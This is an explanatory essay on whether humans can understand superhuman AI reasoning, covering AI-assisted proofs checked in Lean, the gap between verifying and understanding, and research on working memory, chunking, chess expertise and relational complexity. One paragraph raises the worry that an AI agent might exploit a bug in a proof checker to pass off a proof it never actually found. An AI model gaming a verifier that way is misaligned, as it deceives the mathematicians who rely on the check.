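# Cognitive limits on human understanding of superhuman reasoning

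## What counts as understanding, and what could limit it

Cognitive limits are the ways the human mind restricts what people can understand. People can hold only a little in memory at once, work for only a few decades, and think only with concepts that human brains can form. Philosophers have long argued over whether there are truths that humans can never understand. The question now has practical importance because AI systems beat the best chess players and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. People may or may not be able to understand a correct proof, winning strategy or new theory that such a system produces, and it is not obvious in advance what would determine whether they can.

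Two results from 2026 are hard to understand in opposite ways. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse. The counterexample, which Alpöge found with Claude, the company's AI model, is an explicit formula in three variables. The Quantum Calculus blog post *Jacobian conjecture solution* contains a few lines of code that check it, and Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reported that others had verified the result by the next morning. But the check is only algebra. It shows that the formula works, not why such a map exists or how anyone would come to think of it.

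In November Alpöge released a proof, which Claude had also helped to find, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about the prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and Torres (2026) noted in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it came with no paper for people to read. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Nobody could have read it in that time, since reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

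### Verifying, following and understanding

Verifying a result means establishing that it is correct, whether or not one knows why. Following an argument means checking that each step comes from the ones before. Understanding a result means grasping why it holds, well enough to explain it and use the idea elsewhere.

People can verify a proof without following it. Anyone who trusts the programs that checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has good grounds for believing the hypothesis without having followed any of the proof. In one statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they had full confidence in the proof and looked forward to the work that would explain its new ideas.

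Following a proof does not guarantee understanding why its result is true. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n²: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. The standard proof checks the case n = 1 and then shows that if the rule holds for some n, it holds for n + 1, because the next odd number is 2n + 1 and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². A student can confirm every line of this and still have no idea what odd numbers have to do with squares. A drawing of a square of dots, n on a side, can make the connection clear. Enlarging the square by one dot on each side takes a row of n, a column of n and one dot in the corner, which adds up to 2n + 1, the next odd number. The student can then see why adding the next odd number always produces the next square.

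People can also understand a result before it has been verified, so the three activities do not always come in the same order. *After Math*, by the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026), gives the example of William Thurston, whose geometrization theorem for a class of three-dimensional spaces was a major insight but came with incomplete proofs. Jaffe and Quinn complained in 1993 that such work could block a field instead of inspiring it. Thomas Hales had a related problem with the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. His argument was intelligible but so hard to check that he set up a project to have a computer do it.

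De Toffoli and Duede explain these cases by separating two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, pass on and build on. For most of history the two went together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having the ideas behind it. This is why a proof used to be decent evidence that somebody understood something, and why many mathematicians now feel that proofs are losing their value as a stand-in for understanding, as Grant Sanderson reports in *If math is more than proof* (2026).

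De Toffoli and Duede draw a stronger conclusion. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a machine-made proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In their view, OpenAI had supplied an answer without a solution. This is partly a dispute about the word "solution". A proof that only a machine has gone through still settles whether the statement is true, and others can rely on the statement in their own work. But they do not get a method to try on the next problem, which for most mathematicians is a large part of what a proof is for.

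Understanding, unlike correctness, also comes in degrees. The mathematician Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were, where digestion is the work a community does to make a correct proof its own. The most digested was a result about fluids without friction, which had a human-readable proof. Next was a result about the Navier–Stokes equations. Its paper was technically readable and its strategy was broadly clear, but it still needed a properly written proof. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last. All three had Lean versions, so the order does not reflect how certain the results are.

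### What it takes to follow a proof

Following an argument requires working memory, the small store of information a person can hold and manipulate at once. Someone multiplying 47 by 36 without paper has to remember 1,410 (47 × 30) while working out 282 (47 × 6). If they forget the first number, the calculation fails, even though no step is difficult.

Practice eases the problem by binding items into chunks, each of which takes up one place in working memory. A reader of English sees "chessboard" as a single word, while someone who does not know the alphabet sees ten separate shapes. Similarly, a trained mathematician may take in a line of algebra at a glance, while a beginner has to assemble it symbol by symbol. The working memory needed to follow an argument therefore depends on the reader as well as the argument.

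Writing eases it further, since a reader can take a written argument one line at a time, but length remains a limit. A proof is surveyable if a person can go through it from beginning to end. The word has no sharp boundary, because a patient specialist will get through a thousand pages that would stop almost anyone else, but some proofs are clearly not surveyable.

Mathematicians keep their proofs surveyable by skipping routine steps and trusting the reader to fill them in. A formal proof includes every step, written in an artificial language with exact rules. Each step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier steps by one of those rules. A person or a computer can check the proof by comparing each step with the rules, without knowing the subject.

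Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes its kernel in *Riemann con leche* (2026) as a small trusted component that has to check every proof before it counts. If the kernel is sound, a faulty proof will not get through, however large the rest of the system is and whether the proof comes from a person, a program or an AI.

The kernel itself may have bugs, so Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that no two share the same mistake. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. The developers responded by writing checkers and formally proving that these cannot accept a false proof.

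However good proof checkers become, people will still have to read the theorem as stated in Lean and decide whether it means what mathematicians mean by it, because a checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. This is usually easier than reading the proof because the statement is far shorter. Experts had vetted the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's proof appeared.

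### Pictures, tools and swamps

Some philosophers, often called the new mysterians, hold that evolution has left the human mind unable to grasp certain truths, much as a dog cannot grasp prime numbers. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) reply in *The end of science?* that this position conflates several kinds of limit, which they try to distinguish.

They distinguish representational access from imaginative understanding. People have representational access to a part of the world if they can develop an accurate theory or description of it. They have imaginative understanding if they can also grasp that description immediately and intuitively. The example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Its corners are the points whose four coordinates are each 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Four edges meet at every corner and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16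 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Mathematicians can also work out its faces, its symmetries and the shadows it casts in three dimensions, but they may well be unable to picture it as anybody can picture a cube.

Boudry and colleagues conclude that science could advance beyond human comprehension, a possibility they think the linguist Noam Chomsky, a prominent mysterian, overlooked. The tesseract is a weaker example of this than it looks. Someone who can explain why it has 32 edges, and can use the same reasoning to count the edges of a five-dimensional cube, understands it by any ordinary standard, even if they can't picture it. A machine's proof that nobody can explain would be a far more serious case, since people would have the correct representation without understanding why it works.

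How much people can understand also depends on whether we consider a brain alone or include its tools and other people. A brain alone can do little with a complex system such as the Earth's climate, but scientists also have writing, mathematics, computers and each other. Boudry and colleagues compare these aids to the instruments that let people detect ultraviolet light and radio waves, which no one can perceive unaided. They also count a community as something that can understand. Discovering the Higgs boson, a particle, took a huge collaboration, and probably no single physicist knows every detail behind the discovery, but together the physicists do.

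That last step works only if someone understands each piece. In a large collaboration, people can ask around until they find the person who knows why a given part is the way it is. With a very long computation, there may be no such person. So tools can extend understanding or substitute for it, and the climate model could be an example of either.

Finally, Boudry and colleagues distinguish two ways people might experience a limit. A hard limit is a definite point past which no effort helps. With a soft limit, each step takes more effort than the one before, but further progress is always possible. They think a soft limit is much more likely, because scientists have so far always found another way to approach a puzzle, and because nobody can list in advance the tools that people may yet invent. They therefore ask the mysterians to show that no possible combination of tools would help.

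This is a strong reply to anyone who claims to know that the wall exists, but, as Boudry and colleagues concede, it does not show that there is no wall. A swamp can also end an inquiry. If understanding a proof would take a hundred specialists ten years, and nobody will pay for that, people will not understand it, even if they could have.

### What "in principle" adds

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Paul Humphreys, 2009) defines a term that helps make the idea of a hard limit exact. A process is epistemically opaque to a knower X at a time t if X does not know some relevant element of the process at t. Which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process. In a proof, one reader may consider a step essential to the justification while another finds it too trivial to include.

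Opacity in this sense is common and can often be overcome. A textbook proof, for example, is opaque to a student who is still working through it, but only until the student finishes. Humphreys then defined a stronger condition, under which a process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all the relevant elements. This definition does not refer to a time t, so waiting or studying will not help. It is still relative to the knower, so a process could be essentially opaque to a human and fully transparent to some other kind of mind.

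The strength of this claim depends on what counts as part of a knower's nature. Humphreys argues that computer simulations are opaque because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. One could object that a finite computation is a list of simple steps, and that a person with unlimited time and paper could work through them all. Humphreys quotes the philosopher Stöckler making much the same point and dismisses it as fantasy. If human nature includes a human lifespan, no one could work through a long enough computation, but if it includes only the kinds of step a human can take, any finite computation could be worked through.

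A limit on understanding is a limit in principle if no human could overcome it with any amount of time or any tools, and a limit in practice if overcoming it would take more time or effort than people will spend. By these definitions, a simulation that is merely too long to follow in a lifetime runs into a limit in practice, even though it fits Humphreys's definition of essential opacity.

The definition also concerns knowing the elements of a process, which is closer to following the process than to understanding it. A person might know every step without grasping the main idea, or grasp the idea while skipping most of the steps. The definition also applies only to a particular route to a result. Humphreys grants that if mathematicians found an exact solution to a model that now needs simulating, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. A later paper, *Degrees of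 Epistemic Opacity*, treats opacity as a matter of degree, which fits a gradual limit on understanding better than a sharp one.

### Four sources of a limit

An argument could be out of reach if understanding it requires holding more parts in mind at once than working memory allows, and if neither practice nor notation can break it into smaller pieces.

A piece of reasoning could also be out of reach because it has too many steps, even if each one is easy. But length is a property of the written text, and someone may write a shorter version. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that five days after Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof, a group at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, with the same final theorems.

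Rewriting doesn't help when a fact has no short explanation. Some facts may have no explanation shorter than the full calculation that establishes them. People could verify such a fact and perhaps follow parts of the calculation, but there would be nothing more to understand, even for a far more intelligent machine.

The remaining possibility is that a short explanation exists but uses concepts the reader lacks. A teacher can usually supply them, but the mysterians claim that some truths require concepts humans cannot form.

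These limits all look the same from the outside, since in each case a reader gives up. To identify which one is responsible, researchers need a task that rules out the others, such as repeating a string of random digits. The string is short, it contains no idea to explain, and everybody knows what a digit is, so when people lose their place after a handful of digits, the limit must be capacity.

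## The man who learned to recall 79 digits: working memory, chunks and expertise

Most people who hear random digits at one per second can repeat about seven of them in order. In the late 1970s the psychologists William Chase and K. Anders Ericsson, at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether practice could change that. They hired Steve Faloon, an undergraduate with an average memory whom their papers call S.F., and read him digits for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for two years. They made the next string one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake, which kept S.F. working near his limit.

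Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) that his digit span grew from 7 to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. It eventually reached 82.

S.F. made almost no progress in the first four days. Ericsson recalled in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that on the fourth day S.F. said he seemed to have a limit of eight or nine digits and that no strategy made any difference. The next day he repeated 11 digits, 90756629867. Chase and Ericsson (1980) noted in *Skilled Memory* that this was also the first day he reported remembering digits by something other than their sound.

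### How the method worked

S.F. was a serious long-distance runner, and he had begun to hear groups of three or four digits as running times. He had 11 main categories, from the half mile to the marathon, each with many subcategories. Some groups cannot be times, such as 893, because 8:93 would have too many seconds, so he later added ages and dates. In the examples in Chase and Ericsson (1979), *Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, 893 became a very old man of 89.3 years, and 1946 became the year after the Second World War.

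The following string of 19 digits is made up from groups of the kind S.F. coded:

3 4 9 2 1 9 4 6 8 9 3 4 1 8 7 0 5 2 6

| Digits | What he remembers | Where he puts it |
|---|---|---|
| 3492 | a mile in 3:49.2, near the world record | first set, first place |
| 1946 | the year after the war | first set, second place |
| 893 | a man aged 89.3 | second set, first place |
| 418 | a mile in 4:18 | second set, second place |
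| 70526 | the sound of the digits | nowhere; he keeps repeating them |

He chose this division before the string began. After the 3 and the 4 he could tell that the first group was a running time, and after the 9 he knew it was close to the record. While he was still working out the mile, he had to hold the next digits as sounds. Chase and Ericsson sometimes stopped him in the middle of a string to ask what was in his mind, and found that he was about four to seven seconds behind the voice. At any moment he had in mind the group he was coding and up to three newer digits. To recall the string, he went through the places in order, remembered a near-record mile in the first, and got 3492 back from that.

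This account is incomplete because several different times count as a near-record mile, so the label alone is not enough to recall the exact digits. Chase and Ericsson conceded that something else must link the digits to the label. Later experiments found that even expert runners who code a four-digit number as a running time can reliably retrieve only its first two digits from that code. Trained subjects also notice other patterns among the digits, and they seem to use these to recall the rest.

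S.F. might have been wrong about how he remembered the digits, so Chase and Ericsson tested his explanation. On day 42, before he had started using ages, they gave him only strings that could not be split into running times, and his average span fell from 15.9 to 12.7. It would probably have fallen further if he had not adapted, for example by converting 564 into a mile in 6:04 and remembering that he had converted it. A few days later they gave him strings made entirely of running times, and his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

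In another test he had to recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds between hearing a string and recalling it, which should wipe out anything a person keeps in mind by silent repetition. He forgot almost nothing except the last group, which he held as sound, because the coded groups were already in long-term memory. At the beginning of the study he remembered almost none of the digits from an hour's session, and by the end he could recall over 90 percent of them.

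### Groups of groups

Coding digits as running times could not by itself have taken him to 79. With seven places in working memory and four digits in each, he would have stopped at 28. In fact he got into trouble at about 18 digits, because he confused the order of his running times whenever he had more than three or four of them.

On day 32 he started collecting groups into sets, as in the table, and his span rose again until the sets grew beyond four groups. On day 109 he added another level by breaking those large sets into smaller ones, and from then on he never let more than four groups cluster together. Each added level multiplies the capacity. Three levels with room for four items each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 places, and a string of 80 digits needed only 22. Mathematicians get a similar benefit from dividing a long proof into lemmas, since a reader can use a lemma without keeping its proof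 in mind.

The results of two other people show how much the sets mattered. One, also a runner, learned S.F.'s method from Chase and Ericsson, and after about 75 hours he was slightly ahead of where S.F. had been at that stage. The other invented her own codes from dates and times of day, so that 9365342 became September 3, 1965, at 3:42 p.m. Her codes were as precise as S.F.'s, but she had no fixed way of dividing each string and never developed a fixed arrangement for the groups. She kept pace with him up to 18 digits, or about four groups, then stayed there for weeks and gave up.

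After S.F. had practiced for three months, the researchers switched him from digits to consonants. His span dropped to about six, which is normal. Chase and Ericsson concluded that practice had not enlarged his short-term memory, and that the whole improvement came from what he had stored in long-term memory.

### Seven places or four

In a well-known 1956 article, the psychologist George Miller found that people's spans for many kinds of material were about seven items, give or take two. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that Miller meant the number partly as a rhetorical device and cared more about how people get round the limit by chunking. *Working Memory*, a chapter of an online psychology textbook, describes an early demonstration in which a researcher named Smith trained himself to convert every four binary digits into one number, so that 1011 became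 11. His span for binary digits rose from 10 to about 40.

A raw memory span is a poor measure of capacity because people may form chunks that the experimenter doesn't notice. The number of items they recall then overstates the number of places they have in working memory. Someone who hears the letters fbicbsibmirs and recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS can recall 12 letters using four places.

Cowan therefore looked for experiments in which people had little chance to rehearse or form chunks. In some, experimenters presented too many items at once to rehearse in time, or drew people's attention elsewhere while a list was playing. In others, they had people repeat a word aloud, which interferes with rehearsal, or used the same few items on every trial, which limits new associations. Cowan also looked for the point at which performance suddenly becomes slower and less accurate as the number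 of items grows. These methods all gave an average of about four chunks. Cowan's later article *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the range for young adults at three to five.

Cowan acknowledges a weak point in the argument, which is that few of the experimenters had measured chunks directly. Cowan inferred from the design of each task that people were treating every item as one chunk, and took the agreement among the results as evidence for that inference. But Cowan also left out experiments in which people probably grouped the items or had to use some of their capacity for other processing, and a sceptic could say that this selection explains some of the agreement. Some psychologists think that the real limit is how long an unrehearsed memory lasts, and others doubt that short-term memory is a separate system.

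S.F. provides some independent support for the lower number, because he was free to group the digits as he liked and kept settling on three or four digits to a group and three or four groups to a set. On this evidence, Chase and Ericsson put the reliable capacity at three or four units, two decades before Cowan's review.

### What a chess master sees

Chess masters also have remarkable memories for chess positions, and chess, unlike recalling random digits, involves reasoning. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) compared a master, an intermediate player and a beginner. In one task, the players copied a position that stayed in view, and the researchers used each player's successive glances at it to infer which pieces the player took in together. In the other, the players saw a position for five seconds and rebuilt it from memory, and long pauses marked the boundaries between chunks.

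After one look at a chess position from the middle of a game, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the intermediate player 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared and everyone placed only a few. Masters have seen so many positions that they recognise familiar arrangements of several pieces at once, and a random board contains few of these, so the master's advantage came from this knowledge rather than a better memory in general. Masters are usually estimated to know about 50,000 such patterns. The patterns seem to be tied to particular squares, because players recall a position less well when it is reflected left to right.

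This explanation had to be revised. If masters held a position in working memory as a handful of chunks, a distracting task should make them forget it, but such tasks barely affect their recall. Masters can also recall several boards shown one after another. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon, who review these findings in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, proposed that patterns players see very often grow into templates, which are large chunks with a fixed core and empty slots. A master who recognises a familiar type of position retrieves its template from long-term memory and only has to put the remaining pieces in the slots.

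Later experiments also showed that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards. Gobet and Simon could explain this within their theory, since someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few by chance among scattered pieces. But patterns may not explain all of the expert's advantage. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*, David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang argue that part of it comes from strategic knowledge. An expert may see the same plan in two boards that look quite different to a casual player.

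Beginners start building chunks early. Gobet and Jackson (2001, *In Search of Templates*) trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorise positions. Over 15 sessions, both their recall and the size of their chunks grew along the curve that template theory predicts.

### Does practice raise the limit or go round it?

In 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch generalized the lessons of S.F. into a theory they called long-term working memory. In their account, skilled people save intermediate results in long-term memory as they work and keep in mind only a few cues for retrieving them. Ordinary readers do this too. A reader interrupted by a phone call halfway through a chapter can usually pick up the story again after a sentence or two, although nothing from the chapter has stayed in working memory.

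Psychologists disagree about whether this counts as a larger working memory, partly because they define the term differently. S.F.'s working memory grew more than tenfold if the term covers everything a person can get at quickly during a task, but not at all if it covers only what a person can hold without help from earlier learning. Tests with new material can distinguish a larger store from a way of working around a small one. If S.F.'s store had grown, he should have recalled more consonants too, but his recall of consonants did not improve.

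Coding digits into chunks also takes time. When Chase and Ericsson read S.F. three digits per second, he could not code them, and his span fell back to eight or nine. This remained true for more than a year and a half. Later, at five digits per second, he could code one or two groups of three and hold about five more digits as sound, for a total of about 11. In *Memory skills mediating superior memory in a world-class memorist*, Ericsson, Cheng and colleagues note that coding time also appears to have limited the other people who trained their spans beyond 80 digits.

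Chao Lu memorised a very long stretch of the decimals of pi, though his ordinary digit span was normal. *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits* (2009) attributes the feat to thousands of hours of practice at his own pace, using codes much like S.F.'s. A reader of a proof can also set the pace, and so is less limited by the lack of time that stopped S.F. when digits came quickly.

If practice on one kind of material leaves the underlying store unchanged, it should not improve thinking in general. Psychologists have often tested this with computerised training programs. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. People improved on memory tasks like the ones they had practised, but there was no convincing evidence that they got better at reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the control group had also been given something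 to do. An earlier meta-analysis by Jacky Au and colleagues (2015) had found a small gain in reasoning. The two teams disagree mainly about how to treat studies whose control groups did nothing, since people who receive no training may expect less of themselves and try less hard. Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues (2019) pooled several meta-analyses and found that the gains outside memory shrank to about zero once they corrected for this and for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

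### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate a different limit, the speed at which people process information, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They measure it in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely answers. A fast typist who copies 120 words a minute hits about 10 keys per second. English is predictable enough that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister get similar figures for speaking, playing video games and competitive memorising. The sense organs take in something like a billion bits per second.

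S.F. was well within this limit. A random digit is one of ten equally likely possibilities and carries about 3.3 bits, so at one digit per second he took in 3.3 bits per second. The 79 digits carried about 260 bits in total.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski (2025) object that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out most of what the brain does, such as the constant unconscious adjustments that keep a person upright or guide a hand to a cup. They are right, but people follow an argument deliberately, one step at a time, which is much more like typing than balancing.

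A bigger difficulty in applying the estimate to understanding is that the number of bits in a text depends on what the reader can already predict. A specialist who can predict most of a line of algebra can read it much faster than a student at the same number of bits per second. In that sense, chunking and reading speed reflect the same skill. Even so, the estimate makes very long texts look harder to get through. If each of the 17 million lines in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis held 40 bits, a reader at 10 bits per second would need four seconds per line. Reading the whole proof would take about nine years at eight hours every working day.

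### What chunks are made from

S.F. could find patterns in random digits by matching them to running times, ages and dates. There are only 10,000 possible four-digit groups, and his patterns eventually covered nearly all of them. A chess master cannot do this with a random board, because there are vastly more ways to scatter the pieces than any set of learned patterns could cover. Expertise therefore depends on material whose parts recur or come from a set small enough to learn in advance. It makes each chunk larger, but the number of chunks a person can hold in working memory seems to stay the same.

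The chunks also have to be of the right kind. Thinking of 3492 as a near-record mile time helped S.F. to recall it, but would not have helped him to say whether it was divisible by nine. As Chase and Ericsson describe current theories of chess skill, a master's patterns come with an evaluation and with ideas about good moves, so recognising a pattern is part of choosing a move. People who want to understand a machine's argument need chunks like the master's. With S.F.'s method, they could memorise every line of a proof and still not know why the theorem is true.

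A proof built from unfamiliar parts may become manageable if those parts recur often enough for people to learn them. Practice helps much less when a step is the only one of its kind. It may also fail when the difficulty lies in how several quantities depend on one another, because a reader who combines them into a single chunk can no longer see the relation between them.

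## How many variables people can relate at once

Some problems have few parts to remember but are hard because of how those parts depend on one another. Suppose that a person's choice of restaurant depends only on how much money they have. This rule relates two variables, and a list pairing amounts of money with restaurants would capture all of it. The importance of the occasion may also matter, and it may matter more when the person has plenty of money. Working out its effect then requires knowing how much money they have, so three variables have to be considered together. Hunger could add a fourth, if it makes people extravagant only when they are not very poor.

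*Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) defines the relational complexity of a task as the number of interacting variables that a person must consider together in its hardest step. Long tasks can therefore have low relational complexity. For example, counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but none of them is demanding.

Halford and colleagues proposed that adults can relate about four variables at once. They reached this number partly by analogy with the limit of about four chunks in working memory, since a variable, like a chunk, is an independent piece of information of any size. They expected the limit to be approximate because studies of chunks gave a range of values.

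### Graphs about cakes

Graeme Halford tested the proposal with Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They used problems about statistical interactions because people could not easily break them into parts. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all of whom had experience with this kind of data. They looked at bar graphs of made-up results on everyday topics, such as which cakes people like, and completed a written description so that it matched the graph. The numbers below are invented, but they have the same structure as a three-way problem:

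| Cake | Liking when fresh | Liking when frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced chocolate | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Iced carrot | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Plain chocolate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain carrot | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The iced cakes alone show a two-way interaction. People prefer fresh cake to frozen, and this preference is 3 points stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. Among the plain cakes it is only 1 point stronger. This makes a three-way interaction, because the effect of flavour on the preference for fresh cake depends on the icing. A fourth variable, such as whether the cake is rich or low in fat, would double the number of bars from 8 to 16, and the reader would have to decide whether this influence of the icing is greater for rich cakes. A fifth variable would require 32 bars and add another comparison.

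*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) reports that participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and that their confidence fell as the problems became more complex. On five-way interactions they did no better than chance. After the harder problems, they made remarks such as "I kept losing information".

Graphs of more complex interactions also have more bars, which could by itself make them harder to understand, so Halford's team compared problems with equal amounts of information. They matched a three-way interaction, which has 8 bars, with two separate two-way interactions, which have 8 bars between them, and matched four-way interactions with pairs of three-way ones. The number of bars is therefore unlikely to explain the drop from three-way to four-way problems.

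The number four is less certain. In the 1998 article, a three-way interaction counts as a relation among four variables, because the outcome (here, how much people like a cake) is also a variable. A four-way interaction would therefore have five. But the 2005 descriptions encouraged readers to treat the difference between fresh and frozen as one quantity, a preference, which reduces the count to four. The estimate of four therefore assumes that participants thought about the problem that way.

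Heath and Hayes (1998) questioned whether the evidence behind the theory was representative, and whether researchers can cleanly separate considering variables together from considering them in sequence. The result may also partly reflect lack of practice. An online statistics text, *Interaction (8 of 8)*, warns that interactions among four or more variables are very hard to interpret and rarely meaningful, so even experienced researchers probably see few of them. Halford's team wanted unfamiliar problems because people may already have chunks for familiar ones. Their result is about what people can do when they first meet a relation, and does not show how much they could improve with years of study.

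A different kind of experiment also suggests that people forget how things are connected more easily than they forget the things themselves. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word from the list. Longer lists led to more errors, but the wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words that had not been on it, so people still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged.

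In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford concluded that people could not understand a five-dimensional world. This goes too far, because people can reason in steps, as they do with the tesseract.

### Splitting and merging

Halford and colleagues use the term "segmentation" for reasoning in steps. They illustrate the need for it with a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" The question is confusing when taken as a whole, but it can be split into easy steps. Five days before Friday is Sunday, so the day before yesterday was Sunday. That makes today Tuesday and tomorrow Wednesday.

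Finding the steps is the hard part, because people have to see how the parts of a question are related before they can tell where to split it. Halford and colleagues therefore argue that people who cannot represent the structure of a problem cannot work out their own way to split it into steps, though somebody else can teach them one. Most adults can do long multiplication, for example, but few would have invented the method.

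Some relations cannot be split without losing information. Suppose that John plays tennis at the school, John plays soccer at the park, and Mark plays soccer at the park. These facts relate a person, a game and a place, but they can be split into a list of who plays which game and a list of where each game is played without losing any information. Now suppose that Mark also plays soccer at the school. The second list must then include both places for soccer, and anyone who combines the two lists will wrongly conclude that John plays soccer at the school. Adding a third list of who plays where would not prevent this mistake, because John does play tennis at the school. The three variables therefore have to be considered together.

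The other way to reduce the load is to merge several variables into one, which Halford and colleagues call conceptual chunking. Speed depends on distance and time, but a driver reads it as a single number on a dial. Physicists go further by defining acceleration in terms of speed, and force in terms of mass and acceleration. A physicist can then think about force, mass and acceleration as three things, without thinking about the distances and times behind them. People can build very complicated concepts this way without relating more than about four things at once.

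However, merging variables makes the relations among them temporarily inaccessible. A driver reading the speedometer has to go back to distance and time to see that covering twice the distance in half the time would make the speed four times as great.

Merging two variables loses nothing important if the rest of the problem depends on them only through the merged quantity. In symbols, one can merge *a* and *b* in a rule f(a, b, c) if there are functions g and m such that f(a, b, c) = g(m(a, b), c) in every case. In the restaurant example, the natural merger of money and importance into a budget fails this test. A rich person having an ordinary lunch and a poor person celebrating an anniversary may both have a budget of $40, but hunger would make only the rich one spend more. Someone who knows only the budget cannot predict this difference, because the effect of hunger depends on money and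 importance in a way the budget doesn't capture.

People who can neither split a problem nor safely merge its variables may solve a simpler problem instead. Halford and colleagues compare this to analysing a three-factor experiment two factors at a time, which would find most of the effects but miss the three-way interaction. A person who does this will be right about most of the problem and may feel that they understand it.

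### Why some categories are easier to learn

Two relations among the same variables can differ greatly in difficulty. Jacob Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, proposed that how hard a category is to learn depends on how briefly it can be described. Feldman showed people objects that varied in three or four yes-or-no features, along with which objects belonged to a category, and then asked them to sort the objects from memory. Feldman's measure, Boolean complexity, is the number of feature words in the shortest formula that picks out the category using "and", "or" and "not".

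For example, take eight objects that are big or small, red or blue, and round or square. One category contains the four round objects. A full list of its members uses 12 feature words, three for each object. But the list includes every combination of size and colour, so the single word "round" is enough, and the category's Boolean complexity is 1.

Another category contains the big red round object, the big blue square one, the small red square one and the small blue round one. A full list again uses 12 words, but the shortest formula still uses 10: "(big and ((red and round) or (blue and square))) or (small and ((red and square) or (blue and round)))". Knowing any two of an object's features gives no clue about whether it belongs.

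Six basic types of category divide eight such objects into two groups of four. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins found in 1961 that the type defined by one feature is the easiest to learn and the type in the second example is the hardest. Feldman extended the comparison to 76 categories. Boolean complexity, together with whether a category's members outnumbered its non-members, explained about half the variation in difficulty.

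Other researchers soon found that some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible. Feldman scored one of Shepard's six types at 6, but a category of that type, "(round and small) or (square and red)", needs only 4 feature words. The category "(red and round) or (blue and square)" also needs 4, yet it belongs to a type that Shepard's participants found easier. Boolean complexity cannot explain this difference in difficulty.

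The length of a description also depends on the language used. The hardest category above consists of the objects with an odd number of the features big, red and round, so its description is short in a language that has a word for "an odd number of". Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman (2016) used people's learning to infer which logical operations they think with. They found that a rich set of operations fitted the data better than a minimal one.

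Some psychologists doubt that people use formulas. Robert Nosofsky and colleagues (1994) reproduced the order of difficulty of the six types with a model that stores examples, classifies new objects by their similarity to those examples, and learns which features to attend to. Geoffrey Goodwin and Philip Johnson-Laird (2011) argued that people think through the possible kinds of member in a category, so a category is harder when they need to keep more kinds in mind. In all of these accounts, difficulty depends on more than the number of variables.

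### Clauses inside clauses, minds inside minds

Relations can also be nested, as in Halford and colleagues' example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." Readers have to keep three nouns in mind until they reach the verbs, and then work out almost all at once who did what to whom. "The man saw the girl who met the boy who slept" describes the same events, but it is easy to read because each clause makes sense before the next one begins.

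In 1964 George Miller and Stephen Isard asked people to listen to 22-word sentences and repeat them. People coped with one clause nested inside another, differed widely in how well they managed two, and generally failed with three or four. Fred Karlsson (2007) collected 119 real examples of multiple nesting from seven European languages and found none with more than three levels. Multiple nesting was almost absent from speech.

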